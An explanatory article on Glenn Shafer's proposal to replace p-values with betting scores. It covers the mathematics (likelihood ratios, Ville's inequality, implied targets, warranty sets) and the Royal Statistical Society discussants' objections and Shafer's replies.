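# Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting": betting scores as statistical evidence

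## What is a betting score, and why did Shafer want it to replace the p-value?

A betting score measures statistical evidence against a hypothesis. Someone who doubts the hypothesis bets against it at the odds it implies, and the score is the factor by which the bet multiplies the money risked. A bettor who turns $1 into $100 has some reason to think the odds are wrong.

Glenn Shafer is a statistician at Rutgers University. With Vladimir Vovk of Royal Holloway, University of London, he developed game-theoretic probability, which builds the mathematics of probability on games in which one player states odds and another bets at them. In *Testing by betting*, Shafer (2021) proposed that scientists replace the p-value, the most widely used measure of statistical evidence, with the outcome of a bet against a hypothesis. He read the paper to the Royal Statistical Society on 9 September 2020, and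 the society's journal published it the next year with comments from more than twenty discussants and his reply.

### Significance levels and p-values

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which in the simplest case is a probability distribution P for an outcome Y that nobody has yet seen. If Y is the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, the null hypothesis might be that the coin is fair and the tosses are independent. To test P, a statistician can choose in advance a significance level α, often 5%, and a set of outcomes whose total probability under P is α. The statistician rejects P if the outcome falls in this set, called the rejection region. A fair coin gives 59 or more heads about 4.4% of the time, so someone who suspects a bias towards heads could reject at the 5% level if the count is 59 or more.

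Under this rule, 59 heads and 90 heads lead to the same verdict. The p-value distinguishes between them. It is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is also the smallest significance level at which the test would have rejected the hypothesis. For 60 heads in 100 tosses, the p-value is about 0.028, since a fair coin gives 60 or more heads about 2.8% of the time. Many people misread it as the probability that the coin is fair.

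Shafer had two complaints about p-values. The first was that they are too complicated for a wide audience. Interpreting a p-value requires understanding a family of tests, one for every significance level, and he pointed to studies in which statistics teachers and scientists answered questions about p-values incorrectly. The second was that words such as "significance" and "confidence" make results seem objective and encourage people to trust them too much. He conceded that trained statisticians have used p-values effectively for two centuries, but he worried about the millions of students who learn the method each year, some of whom will go on to use it.

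Shafer cited failed replications in psychology as a sign of trouble, along with a large study of medical databases in which researchers tested null hypotheses known to be true and rejected about half of them at a nominal 5% level. The database study supports his case less than it may seem to. If the data are biased, the distribution P is wrong even when the drug has no effect, so a bettor would also make money betting against P.

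### The bet and its score

Shafer's alternative treats anyone who asserts P as a seller who must offer every payoff at its expected value under P. The doubter chooses a bet S, which fixes an amount S(y) to be paid for each possible outcome y. No amount may be negative, so the doubter can lose the price and nothing more. The price is E_P(S), the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities under P. When the outcome y arrives, the betting score is

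S(y) / E_P(S).

Doubling every payoff also doubles the price and leaves the score unchanged, so one can scale the bet to cost 1, and the score is then the payoff S(y). The bet can use trivial sums or play money. Shafer insisted that the bettor is "betting merely to make a point", so how much the bettor values money is irrelevant. But the bettor must declare the bet before seeing the outcome. As a rough scale, he suggested that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1000 might count as conclusive.

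A test at a fixed significance level α already fits this description. The bettor pays $1 and receives $1/α if the outcome lands in the rejection region and nothing otherwise. The price is fair because the expected payoff under P is α × $1/α = $1. At the 5% level, the payoff is $20, so a rejection is a betting score of 20. Shafer extends this by allowing bets that are not all-or-nothing, so the payoff can rise gradually as the outcome gives stronger evidence against P.

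A p-value of 0.028 can't be converted into a betting score by taking its reciprocal, 1/0.028, or about 35. A bet on "60 heads or more" would have paid about 35 to 1, but nobody placed that bet. To choose 60 as the threshold, one had to know that the coin would come up heads 60 times, and Shafer calls it cheating to pretend otherwise. There is also a mathematical objection. In the ideal case, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so the expected value of 1/p is infinite and no finite price would buy a bet with that payoff.

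Shafer favors the language of betting mainly because it reminds readers that conclusions are uncertain. Everyone knows that a long shot can win by luck, so a reader who hears that someone multiplied their money by 20 will think of luck without prompting. This is plausible, but it relies on common experience, and the paper reports no experiment on how people understand betting scores and p-values.

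### Betting more than once

Scientists seldom stop at one test. Shafer imagines a weather forecaster who decides each day, on a whim, what to forecast, such as the amount of rain or the temperature at 10 a.m. A doubter starts with $1 and each day buys a payoff at its expected value under the forecaster's probabilities, never spending more than they have. If the doubter has $1000 after a year or two, that is convincing evidence against the forecaster. This test doesn't require a probability distribution for the whole series of forecasts, and none exists. In the formal version of the game, Forecaster states the probabilities, Sceptic bets and Reality decides the outcomes.

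Sceptic's capital grows by multiplication. Suppose the first bet, S₁, costs 1 and pays S₁(y₁). Sceptic then puts all of this money into a second bet, S₂, which costs 1 per unit, and so buys S₁(y₁) units. After the second outcome, the capital is S₁(y₁) × S₂(y₂). Sceptic can bet everything and still be cautious by choosing a payoff that returns most of the money whatever happens, which is equivalent to holding cash back.

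Sceptic may never lose more than the original stake. Without this rule, success would mean little, as Shafer warned in the slides for his talk *Testing by Betting* (2020), because a bettor can manufacture a winning record by betting more when behind. For example, a gambler who bets $1 on a fair coin and doubles the bet after every loss will nearly always finish $1 ahead. But after six straight losses, he is $63 down and needs another $64 to continue. If he then wins, he has turned $127 into $128, so his score, counting all the money he risked, is barely above 1.

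The same accounting applies to a scientist who keeps testing until she finds an effect. In Shafer's example, she tests 20 slightly different chemicals at the 5% level and gets a "significant" result only on the 20th. The usual Bonferroni correction multiplies the significance level by the number of tests, giving 100%, or no evidence at all. In betting terms, she staked $1 on each test, lost the first 19 bets and received $20 from the last, so her score is 20/20, or 1. Shafer thinks this may be too harsh. If the first 19 results were promising but not significant, her all-or-nothing bets gave her no credit for them. If she had made graduated bets and carried her capital from one experiment to the next, 20 scores of only 1.1 each would multiply to about 6.7. This helps only if the early results were promising, because repeated scores slightly below 1 would shrink her capital.

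### A hundred tosses of a coin

Suppose Sceptic doubts that a coin is fair and suspects that it favours heads. On each toss Sceptic buys a payoff that multiplies the current capital by 1.2 on heads and by 0.8 on tails. For a fair coin the average of the two factors is 1, so the price is right. After 100 tosses with 60 heads the capital is

1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5

times the original stake. On Shafer's scale this merits attention and is far from conclusive. Exactly 50 heads would have left Sceptic with about 13 cents on the dollar, and the bet does not break even until the count passes 55. It would also do badly against a coin that favoured tails, so a low score need not mean that the coin is fair. Which alternative a bet favours, and how large a score one could have hoped for, are questions about likelihood ratios and implied targets.

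How surprising would a large score be if the null hypothesis were true? For a single bet the answer comes from Markov's inequality. If a payoff is never negative and its expected value is 1, the chance that it reaches 1/α is at most α:

P(S ≥ 1/α) ≤ α.

The chance of multiplying one's money by 20 or more in a single bet against a true hypothesis is at most 5%, because if the payoff reached 20 more often than that, those occasions alone would push its average above 1.

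Ville's inequality extends this to a whole sequence of bets. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that Sceptic's capital will ever reach 1/α is again at most α. The lecture notes by Ramdas (2018), in *Proof of Ville's inequality*, derive this by considering the first time the capital reaches the threshold. Suppose Sceptic quits as soon as the capital reaches 20. The betting is still fair, so the expected final capital is at most 1, and by Markov's reasoning Sceptic ends with 20 or more at most 5% of the time. Sceptic ends with 20 or more exactly when the capital would have reached 20 at some point, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is also at most 5%. If a coin is fair, a tester can therefore check the score after every toss and stop whenever it looks good enough, and the chance of ever seeing a score of 20 is still at most 5%.

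### Stopping and continuing at will

Ordinary p-values give no such protection. Someone who recomputes the p-value after every toss and stops once it drops below 0.05 will eventually reject a fair coin. Statisticians have called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" since the 1950s. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2023), which Shafer co-wrote with Ramdas, Grünwald and others, describes a well-known 2010 psychology study that seemed to show benefits from "power posing". Its lead author later disavowed the conclusion and explained that the team had run about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking the effect along the way. In an anonymous survey of over 2000 psychologists, 56% admitted that they had checked whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

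A promising result is often a good reason to do another experiment. Shafer (2023), in *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting*, distinguishes optional stopping from optional continuation. Optional stopping means cutting a fully planned study short according to a rule adopted at the outset. Optional continuation means deciding, after seeing results, whether and how to collect and test more data, perhaps in an experiment that nobody had thought of at the start. Ville's inequality covers optional stopping. It requires a probability distribution for the whole sequence and a betting strategy fixed in advance, and Shafer admits that it was "careless" of people, himself included, to cite it as the authority for optional continuation.

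Shafer bases optional continuation on the principle that a series of bets discredits a forecaster to the extent that it has multiplied the initial stake, however the bettor chose each bet and however long the betting went on. He does not try to derive this principle from any theorem. Traditional testing also rests on a principle, sometimes called Cournot's principle, that an event specified in advance counts as evidence against a distribution if it happens despite having very small probability under that distribution. Shafer suggests taking the betting principle as basic instead, partly because the public can understand it and partly because placing a bet requires specifying it in advance. This will not satisfy those who want every statistical guarantee to be a theorem about one probability distribution, but no such distribution exists when the first result has inspired the second experiment.

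This freedom comes with rules. The bettor may not add new money to keep going, and someone who has made several separate bets against the same theory must report the total won divided by the total staked, including the losing bets. The bettor must also report the capital held when the betting stops, because, as Shafer puts it, "You do not have the money if you kept betting and lost it." Suppose that in the coin example 52 of the first 80 tosses came up heads, which left Sceptic with about 25 times the stake. Only 8 of the last 20 tosses were heads, so the capital fell to 7.5 times the stake. The score is therefore 7.5, though it would have been about 25 if Sceptic had stopped at toss 80.

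Sceptic's peak capital cannot serve as a betting score, because nobody could have bought that payoff for 1. After one toss of a fair coin, for example, the higher of Sceptic's starting and present capital is either 1.2 or 1, which averages 1.1. The reciprocal of the peak does qualify as a p-value, by Ville's inequality. For the peak of 25 it is 0.04, but this has only the weaker force of a p-value because no one had named 25 as the target beforehand. Ramdas and colleagues note that one can also shrink the peak until it is a fair payoff.

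### Jean Ville and the older history

Probability theory began with bets. Blaise Pascal and Christiaan Huygens found the value of a payoff by constructing a betting strategy that would produce it. In Shafer's account, Jacob Bernoulli then replaced Huygens's betting arguments with reasoning about equally possible cases, and mathematicians have played down the bettor ever since to make probabilities look more objective.

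The French mathematician Jean Ville brought attention back to the bettor. Richard von Mises had proposed in 1928 that no system for selecting which throws to bet on should improve a gambler's chances. In 1939 Ville replaced this with a stronger condition, that a bettor who risks only a fixed sum should not grow rich without limit, even by varying the size of the bets and the side on which they are placed. He also proved that an event has probability zero exactly when some such strategy makes the bettor infinitely rich if the event happens. Ville himself called the inequality the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because it shows how small a chance a gambler with one unit of capital has of winning everything the casino owns.

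Casino-goers of the time called almost any betting strategy a martingale. Ville used the word for the strategy's capital as it changes from round to round, and Joseph Doob then brought it into modern probability theory with an abstract definition that did not involve betting. Ville studied infinite sequences of play and did not consider statistical testing. Statisticians later used martingales widely, and Ramdas and colleagues trace close relatives of testing by betting to Abraham Wald in the 1940s and Herbert Robbins in the 1960s and 1970s, though these ideas remained in a small niche until about 2017. Shafer therefore claimed little novelty for the mathematics. But he had not found anywhere in the statistical literature the idea that the successive values of a martingale already measure the evidence, with no need to translate them into significance levels or p-values.

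## How does a betting score measure evidence, and when does it disagree with a p-value?

In the coin example, Sceptic's bet multiplied the money by 1.2 on heads and by 0.8 on tails. A fair coin gives each side probability 1/2. Multiplying each factor by 1/2 gives 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1 and are the probabilities of heads and tails for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The bet implies this coin as the alternative to a fair one, even if Sceptic never thought of it.

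### The score as a likelihood ratio

The same calculation works for any bet. Suppose P is a discrete distribution and the bet S costs 1, so that

Σ S(y)P(y) = 1.

Neither payoffs nor probabilities can be negative, so the products S(y)P(y) are nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. They therefore form a probability distribution, which Shafer calls the implied alternative, Q. Dividing by P(y), where it is positive, gives

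S(y) = Q(y)/P(y).

The betting score is thus a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed outcome under Q divided by its probability under P. A score of 5 means the outcome was five times as probable under the implied alternative as under the null hypothesis.

Conversely, if P gives every outcome positive probability, every likelihood ratio against P is the payoff of a bet that costs 1. For any distribution Q, the payoff Q(y)/P(y) is never negative, and its expected value under P is Σ (Q(y)/P(y)) P(y) = Σ Q(y) = 1. For continuous outcomes, densities replace probabilities.

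Statisticians have long used likelihood ratios to measure evidence, but a ratio of 5 had no obvious practical meaning. Xiao-Li Meng, a discussant of Shafer's paper, credited the betting score with giving it one. He added that a ratio of densities is harder to explain to the public than a ratio of probabilities.

A low score favours P over Q, but P may still be wrong. Suppose P is a fair coin, Q is a coin that favours heads, and the real coin favours tails. After 35 heads in 100 tosses, Sceptic would have kept about 0.03 cents of each dollar, yet a fair coin gives 35 heads or fewer only about 0.2% of the time. After such a result, Shafer advises trying a rather different bet next time.

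### Why maximise the logarithm?

Suppose Sceptic has a particular alternative Q in mind. Shafer recommends the bet Q/P because, if Q is true, no other bet has a higher expected logarithm. This follows from Gibbs's inequality, which holds for every distribution R:

E_Q[ln(Q/P)] ≥ E_Q[ln(R/P)].

Every bet that costs 1 has the form R/P for some R, so the inequality covers them all. To prove it, we subtract the left side from the right, which leaves E_Q[ln(R/Q)]. Since ln x ≤ x − 1, this difference is at most E_Q[R/Q] − 1. E_Q[R/Q] is a sum of probabilities under R, so it cannot exceed 1, and the difference is zero or negative.

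In 1956, John L. Kelly Jr., a researcher at Bell Labs, explained why to use the logarithm of the score rather than the score itself. When a bettor reinvests, the scores multiply, so their logarithms add. By the law of large numbers, the average logarithm settles near its expected value, so the bettor with the highest expected logarithm ends up with the fastest-growing capital.

If the coin really does land heads 60% of the time, Sceptic's capital typically grows by about 2% per toss. A bettor who wanted the highest expected score would stake everything on heads each time, doubling the money or losing it all. After 100 tosses this bettor's expected capital is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million times the stake, but the chance of having any money left is about 1 in 15 billion trillion, because every toss must land heads. Even a smaller overbet, which multiplies capital by 1.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails,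 leaves only about 3% of the stake after 60 heads and 40 tails, although the bettor was right that the coin favours heads.

Kelly's argument no longer applies when there is no next bet. A factory that tests a widget once, and then either sells it or sends it back for rework, needs only a decision. If the threshold for that decision is a score of 1/α, the factory should maximise the probability of reaching it. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1928 by adding the outcomes with the largest Q/P to the rejection region until their total probability under P is α.

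Shafer shows that no graduated bet has a better chance of reaching 1/α under Q than the best all-or-nothing bet, which is the Neyman–Pearson test. Any graduated bet can be made all-or-nothing by reducing its payoff to exactly 1/α wherever it reaches that amount and to zero everywhere else. This leaves the chance of reaching 1/α unchanged and does not raise the price. But a single failure of the Neyman–Pearson test leaves the bettor with nothing to carry forward, which is a drawback when research continues.

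### Implied targets

The implied target is the score that a bettor can hope for if the implied alternative is true:

S* = exp(E_Q[ln S]).

The implied target for Sceptic's 100 tosses is about 7.5, the same as the score from 60 heads. The coin therefore landed heads as often as the implied alternative predicted, and the score was inconclusive because the experiment was too small. An implied target of 100 would have required about 229 tosses.

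Researchers conventionally plan studies using power, the probability that a test at a fixed significance level will reject the null hypothesis if a stated alternative is true. Power depends on the significance level, which a researcher who reports a p-value need not have chosen. A researcher can also avoid discussing power by not stating an alternative. Shafer's target can't be avoided this way, because the bet S and the null hypothesis P determine it. The target's logarithm, E_Q[ln S], equals E_P[S ln S], which doesn't involve the alternative Q.

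Shafer hopes that journals will require researchers to state the target. Journals could then provisionally accept a study before anyone knows the result, if its alternative is plausible and its target is high. This would weaken the incentive to find significance by any means.

### Three examples

Shafer compares the two approaches in three examples. In all three, Y is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 under the null hypothesis, and the alternative changes only the mean, to m. The score is exp((2my − m²)/200), and the implied target is exp(m²/200). The power is for a one-sided 5% test, which rejects when y is above about 16.45.

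| Alternative mean | Outcome y | p-value | Power | Implied target | Betting score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30 | 0.00135 | 6% | 1.005 | 1.34 |
| 37 | 16.5 | 0.0495 | about 98% | 939 | 0.477 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.3085 | 64% | 7.39 | 0.368 |

With an alternative mean of 1, the study tests for a tiny effect in very noisy data. The p-value is low and the 5% test rejects P, but the outcome is three standard deviations from the null mean and 2.9 from the alternative mean, so it barely distinguishes between them. Shafer calls the low p-value a misleading verdict in favour of Q. That is fair if readers take a rejection as support for an effect of size 1. But a p-value does not compare P with Q, and an outcome of 30 is surprising under both. A bet on an alternative mean of 30 would have scored about 90. The score of 1.34 therefore reflects how poorly the study could distinguish a mean of 0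 from a mean of 1, and P may still be badly wrong.

The two measures disagree more sharply in the second example. The study had high power, and the outcome just crosses the threshold for rejection. An all-or-nothing bet at the 5% level would have paid 20 times its stake, but the bet Q/P loses more than half its stake because 16.5 is closer to 0 than to 37, and so is about twice as probable under the null hypothesis as under the alternative. Changing the alternative mean helps only a little. Even a bettor who had guessed 16.5 exactly would have scored only 3.9. Here a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence against P.

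In the third example, the p-value of 0.31 provides no evidence against P, but researchers often misread such values as support for the null hypothesis. The score of 0.368 means that the outcome was about 2.7 times as probable under P as under Q, a difference too small to merit attention. Shafer values the score because it gives both the direction and the strength of the evidence. It still needs careful reading, because even if the alternative is true, this bet loses money about 16% of the time, which a reader could not infer from the target of 7.39 alone.

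Biostatisticians Chloe Krakauer and Kenneth Rice reached similar conclusions using Bayesian methods. They compared the standard test with a rule that never decides whether an effect is positive or negative. The test did worse than this rule when its power was 12.2% or less. It met their standard for meriting attention, cutting the risk to a fifth, when its power was at least 80%. Shafer says an expert would draw the same conclusions from these examples without mentioning bets.

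Christian Hennig objected that Shafer's examples rely on unrealistically precise alternatives. A test that rejects for large values of some statistic implicitly tests against every distribution that makes those values more probable than P does, and Hennig saw no reason to commit to one of them. He liked the implied alternative as a way to understand tests but thought it too sophisticated for communicating results. He also feared that readers would wrongly conclude that the data had established a specific alternative.

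Shafer agreed that the concept could be abused in its own ways, and replied that different audiences need different levels of detail. Newspapers can report the score alone, and researchers can learn about bets and implied targets, which he considers less confusing than the significance levels, p-values and power they study now. This reply addresses Hennig's worry about communication better than his worry about precision. In the first example, the score was 1.34 or 90 depending on the alternative. A bettor can reduce this dependence by splitting the stake between alternatives, because an average of bets is also a bet. Splitting it equally between a mean of 1 and a mean of 20 would have given a score of about 28.

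### Converting p-values into scores

Shafer expects p-values to survive, so people will want to compare them with betting scores. A conversion must shrink the reciprocal 1/p to a payoff with expected value 1 when p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Shafer's favourite rule is

1/√p − 1.

The formula 1/√p − 1 converts a p-value into a betting score. If p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as it is under the null hypothesis, 1/√p averages 2, so the score has an expected value of 1. A p-value of 0.05 becomes a score of about 3.5, 0.01 becomes 9, and 0.001 becomes about 31.

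A converted p-value is a bet, so it has its own implied alternative. Shafer illustrates this with a set of dice throws in which 5s and 6s came up 106,602 times, when fair dice would have given about 105,224. The statistician R. A. Fisher calculated that fair dice would produce so large a deviation with a probability of about 1 in 5 million. The rule converts this into a score of roughly 2000. The implied alternative has much heavier tails than the null hypothesis and gives such a deviation a probability of about 1 in 1000. In the first normal example, the rule would give a score of about 26 instead of 1.34, because it amounts to a bet on large outcomes in general rather than on a mean of 1.

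Shafer called the choice of rule "fundamentally arbitrary" and said he liked this one because it is easy to remember and calculate. The epidemiologist and statistician Sander Greenland (2021) disagreed in *There are natural scores*. He found the rule "most unnatural" and preferred −log p, which has a long history as a measure of information. With base-2 logarithms, a p-value of 0.05 becomes 4.3 bits, so the result is about as surprising as four heads in a row from a fair coin.

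Shafer replied that he wanted to test hypotheses and combine tests, which requires a payoff with expected value 1. The base-2 logarithm, −log₂ p, has an expected value of about 1.44, so it doesn't qualify. The natural logarithm, −ln p, does, as Greenland had pointed out and Shafer granted. Shafer still objected that −ln p grows too slowly to match established opinion about the strength of evidence. It reaches 10 only when p is about 0.00005, whereas his own rule reaches 10 when p is about 0.008.

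Harold Jeffreys, a pioneer of Bayesian testing, treated a p-value of 5% as roughly equivalent to a ratio of √10, or 3.16, and a p-value of 1% as equivalent to 10, as Vovk (2021) noted in *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*. Shafer's rule gives similar values, 3.47 and 9. Vovk also compared Shafer's rule with a rule of thumb from the statistician I. J. Good, who put the ratio between 1/(30p) and 3/(10p). At 1% this range runs from 3.3 to 30, which includes both Shafer's 9 and the 4.6 that −ln p gives. These comparisons support Shafer's rule as a reasonable convention, but they don't show that it is the only one.

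Converting a p-value into a betting score also loses evidence. Vovk converted a p-value of 0.005 into a score of 13.1, then took the reciprocal to get back to a p-value. The result was 0.076, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. Someone who wants a betting score is better off choosing a bet at the outset.

### Warranty sets

Betting can also help estimate an unknown quantity θ. The statistician imagines that Sceptic knows θ, and writes down a betting strategy for him for each possible value. She doesn't know θ herself, but once she has the data she can calculate how much money Sceptic would have for each value. The 1/α-warranty set contains the values for which he has multiplied his stake by less than 1/α. So if the true value is outside the 20-warranty set, Sceptic has multiplied his money by at least 20.

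One strategy yields a warranty set for every level, and the 100-warranty set contains the 20-warranty set. An analyst can combine studies by multiplying Sceptic's scores for each value of θ, as if Sceptic had carried his winnings from one study to the next. The statistician may still conclude from other strong evidence that the true value lies outside a warranty set and that Sceptic was lucky.

In the discussion of the paper, Philip Dawid asked whether warranty sets have anything like the coverage property of confidence intervals. A method for constructing 95% confidence intervals must capture the true value with probability at least 95%, whatever that value is. Shafer answered that a 1/α-warranty set is the same as a (1 − α)-confidence set in the standard parametric case, where each value of θ determines a probability distribution for all the data. By Markov's inequality, Sceptic has at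 most a 5% chance of multiplying his money by 20 or more when he bets against the true value, so a 20-warranty set contains that value at least 95% of the time. Conversely, one can produce any 95% confidence set by having Sceptic make an all-or-nothing bet against each value.

Shafer conceded that he should have said this in the paper. In the standard case, then, a warranty is a new interpretation of a familiar object and shares its problems. A warranty offers more when one study inspires another, unplanned one, because Sceptic can keep betting and the statistician can still state a warranty.

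### Measurements with bounded errors

Suppose a statistician measures a quantity μ repeatedly and knows only that each error lies between −1 and 1 and has an expected value of zero. If she plans 100 measurements, she can obtain a 20-warranty that μ is within 0.272 of their average.

The strategy comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to stray. Vovk (2007), in *Hoeffding's inequality in game-theoretic probability*, showed that for any number h, Sceptic can turn $1 into at least

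exp(h(e₁ + … + eₙ) − nh²/2)

dollars after n errors e₁, …, eₙ. Sceptic puts half the stake on a positive h and half on its negative, to guard against errors in both directions. For N planned measurements, the best choice is h = √(2 ln 40)/√N, or about 2.72/√N. If the average error is at least this far from zero after N measurements, one half of the stake alone has grown enough to give a score of 20. For N = 100, the distance is 0.272.

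Shafer's paper also states that a single strategy guarantees a score of 20 at every n for which the average error exceeds 2.72/√n. This is a mistake, because the constant 2.72 applies only when the number of measurements is fixed in advance. If Sceptic uses the strategy designed for 100 measurements but continues to 400, an average error of 2.72/√400, or 0.136, guarantees him only about half his stake.

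No other strategy can guarantee to multiply Sceptic's money by 20 whenever the average error exceeds 2.72/√n. Suppose each error is 1 or −1 with equal probability. According to the law of the iterated logarithm, the average error's distance from zero repeatedly gets close to √(2 ln ln n)/√n. Since ln ln n grows without limit, the average is certain to exceed 2.72/√n eventually. Such a strategy would therefore be certain to multiply Sceptic's money by 20 in a fair game, but Ville's inequality limits the chance of this to 5%.

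An interval that remains valid at every sample size must be wider than one for a sample size chosen in advance. After 100 measurements, a formula from Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, gives about ±0.40, compared with ±0.272 for the fixed-sample interval. Statisticians can choose the sample sizes at which the interval is tighter, but *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that a bound that is tighter for large samples must be looser for small ones, because the total probability of error is limited. A statistician who knows roughly how many measurements she will make can use a method from *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020), which keeps the interval close to the fixed-sample width over a chosen range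 of sample sizes.

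## What did the discussants object to, and how did Shafer reply?

Shafer recommended betting scores mainly because they are simpler than p-values. Many discussants liked the mathematics but doubted it would make statistics easier, and some thought betting language would cause new problems.

### Is betting easier to understand?

Philip Dawid, who proposed the vote of thanks, hoped the idea would catch on. But he thought that statisticians and scientists, who are trained to think in other terms, might struggle with betting, which comes naturally to racegoers and poker players. Barbara Osimani found betting scores no easier to understand than p-values or Bayesian methods. Christian Hennig considered statistical inference difficult in any language, because people want certainty that statisticians cannot supply.

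Paul Vos defended the p-value and blamed the confusion about it on the usual talk of endless hypothetical repetitions of an experiment. He suggested imagining a bowl with one ball for every sample that could arise under the null hypothesis. The p-value is then the proportion of balls at least as extreme as the one observed. Shafer agreed that talk of repetition misleads, partly because it draws attention away from series of different, unplanned tests.

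Frank Coolen, who seconded the vote of thanks, pointed out that someone must still decide what to bet on. Suppose ten independent observations are normal with mean 0, and their standard deviation is 1 under the null hypothesis and 2 under the alternative. If the observations average exactly 0 but their squares average 4, a bet on the average alone scores 0.5, while a bet on the individual observations scores about 3200. An expert would see why, but Coolen feared others would be confused. Shafer replied that implied targets help in choosing between experiments. They would help here, since the target is about 2.2 for the first bet and 3200 for the second.

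Christine Chai of Microsoft was more hopeful. Her colleagues in industry advise leaving p-values out of presentations, and she thought betting was easier to explain because people can imagine real money at stake. But she also said that people will bet more against a hypothesis when the evidence against it is stronger. That is closer to the theory of Bruno de Finetti, who measured people's opinions by the bets they would accept. A betting score, as Shafer stressed, measures how a bet came out, regardless of the size of the stake. If a sympathetic specialist can confuse the two ideas, newspaper readers may too.

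In the online chat, participants asked for experiments, which journals would probably want to see before recommending the method. Judith ter Schure, an applied statistician, offered to try to design one. Shafer wondered whether the subjects should be teenagers, and imagined giving them two reports about an app that predicts rainfall. In the first, he bet against the app for a year, turned $1 into $10 and concluded that the app is doing badly. In the second, he built a statistical model of the app's predictions, found errors so large that he would expect them only 1% of the time, and concluded that the app is doing badly if his model is right. He asked which report a teenager would remember and be able to repeat to a classmate.

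It is probably the first. The comparison is reasonably fair, since Shafer's conversion rule turns a p-value of 0.01 into a score of 9. But a teenager can repeat a sentence without understanding it. Experimenters would also need to ask what she infers from the report, such as whether she now thinks there is a 90% chance that the app is bad, or realises that a different bet might have lost money.

No published experiment appears to have tested this for betting scores or for e-values, which is what many statisticians now call such scores. Ter Schure (2022), in *ALL-IN meta-analysis*, still expected such methods to make results "much easier to communicate". *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) compares e-values with 21 criteria that various schools of statistics have set for a measure of evidence, but the comparison is conceptual and involves no test on readers.

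Stephen Senn warned in the discussion of Shafer's paper that replacing p-values would not by itself end abuse. The closest evidence supports him. It concerns Bayes factors, an older alternative to p-values that compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Wong et al. (2022) examined 73 psychology publications that used Bayes factors and found eight questionable ways of reporting or interpreting results, each of which occurred more than once.

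### Which bet should one place?

A bettor must choose among all possible payoffs, whereas a statistician running a conventional test chooses among rejection regions. If the bettor has a particular alternative in mind, the likelihood ratio determines the choice, but otherwise Dawid saw "an embarrassment of riches". He asked whether one could place several bets and report the highest score, perhaps with a correction.

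Shafer replied that a correction is possible, but that averaging the bets is easier and usually better. Suppose Sceptic thinks a coin is biased but does not know which way, and so puts half the stake on the earlier bet, which favours heads, and half on its mirror image, which favours tails. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the average scores about 3.7, whereas the first bet alone would have scored 7.5. After 35 heads, the first bet alone would have lost almost everything, but the average scores about 28. Splitting the stake equally among k bets guarantees at least 1/k of the best bet's score.

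This guarantee weakens as k grows, and it helps little if all the bets are poor, so the bettor still needs judgement. Ter Schure explained that applied statisticians might bet on the smallest effect they would be unwilling to miss, rather than the effect they think most likely, even if this means forgoing profit on smaller effects. Studies with different minimum effects are then harder to combine. Shafer suggested starting from a statistic T that is large when the null hypothesis fails in the way that matters. If T is never negative, T/E_P(T) has expected value 1 and can serve as the bet.

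Jorge Mateu asked about complex spatial models, whose probabilities statisticians can find only by simulation. Shafer replied that simulation gives a mean more easily than the small tail probability needed for a p-value. A bettor can use a test statistic T divided by its mean as the betting score. Estimating a tail probability of 0.001 with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100,000 simulations, but about 100 will estimate T's mean equally well if T's standard deviation equals its mean. The bet may be weak, however; if T can never exceed three times its mean, the score can never exceed 3.

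Senn objected that a bet on the outcome of a clinical trial can be fair and still be irrelevant if it ignores what the researchers know about the patients. Averaging does not solve this problem, and neither does Shafer's reply that the statistician must decide how to use such information.

### Play money and real money

Harry Crane, a colleague of Shafer's at Rutgers, saw little point in a fictitious bet. He wanted people to disregard statistical claims unless the statistician faces real consequences for being wrong. In *Mitigating the Freeroll Effect in Statistical Research* (2020), he argued that scientists enjoy something like a freeroll, the gambler's term for a bet that cannot lose, because they gain from publishing while society bears the risk that their findings are wrong. Ryan Martin also thought that the language of betting would lose some of its meaning if scientists only pretended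 to bet.

Dawid and Hennig worried about the opposite danger, that betting would seem too real. Dawid mentioned betting's "dubious moral connotations". Hennig pointed to problem gambling and to differences between men's and women's attitudes to betting. He also noticed that the gambler in a story Shafer had quoted from Kelly is a man whose wife allows him to bet a dollar a week.

Shafer shared some of this distaste for betting and had always voted against relaxing the laws on it, but he did not think that keeping people from understanding betting would reduce it. He suspected that statisticians avoid the subject more because they want to look objective than because they have moral objections. This reply answers Dawid's point better than Hennig's, because people who dislike gambling or know little about it may still misread a betting score.

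Shafer did not answer Crane directly. The score itself creates no real penalties, though journals or funders could add them without changing it. Arthur Paul Pedersen raised the related question of whether small stakes really make the bettor's attitude to money irrelevant. This matters for de Finetti's method, which infers probabilities from the bets people accept. In Shafer's method, the null hypothesis states the probabilities, so the bettor's attitude to money may affect which bet they choose but not how the score is calculated.

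Shafer, in *On Testing by Imaginary Betting*, later made the pretence explicit and set out five principles for it:

1. A large score discredits the forecaster, provided that the bettor has added no money to the original stake.
2. A bettor who obtains a large score against each of several forecasters of the same outcome has discredited them all, because the total stake has also grown by a large factor.
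3. If a forecaster has consistently withstood certain betting strategies, one may predict that it will withstand similar ones.
4. If bets that the forecaster has withstood can reproduce a payoff, their cost may serve as a prediction of that payoff.
5. Such predictions can support conclusions about unknown quantities. Someone who has tested an instrument on known lengths can predict its errors on an unknown length, and so put bounds on that length.

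The third principle is a restricted form of Cournot's principle. Events of very small probability happen all the time, as in every lottery, so Shafer's version covers only strategies that someone has already tried against the forecaster. It rests on the assumption that the future will resemble the past.

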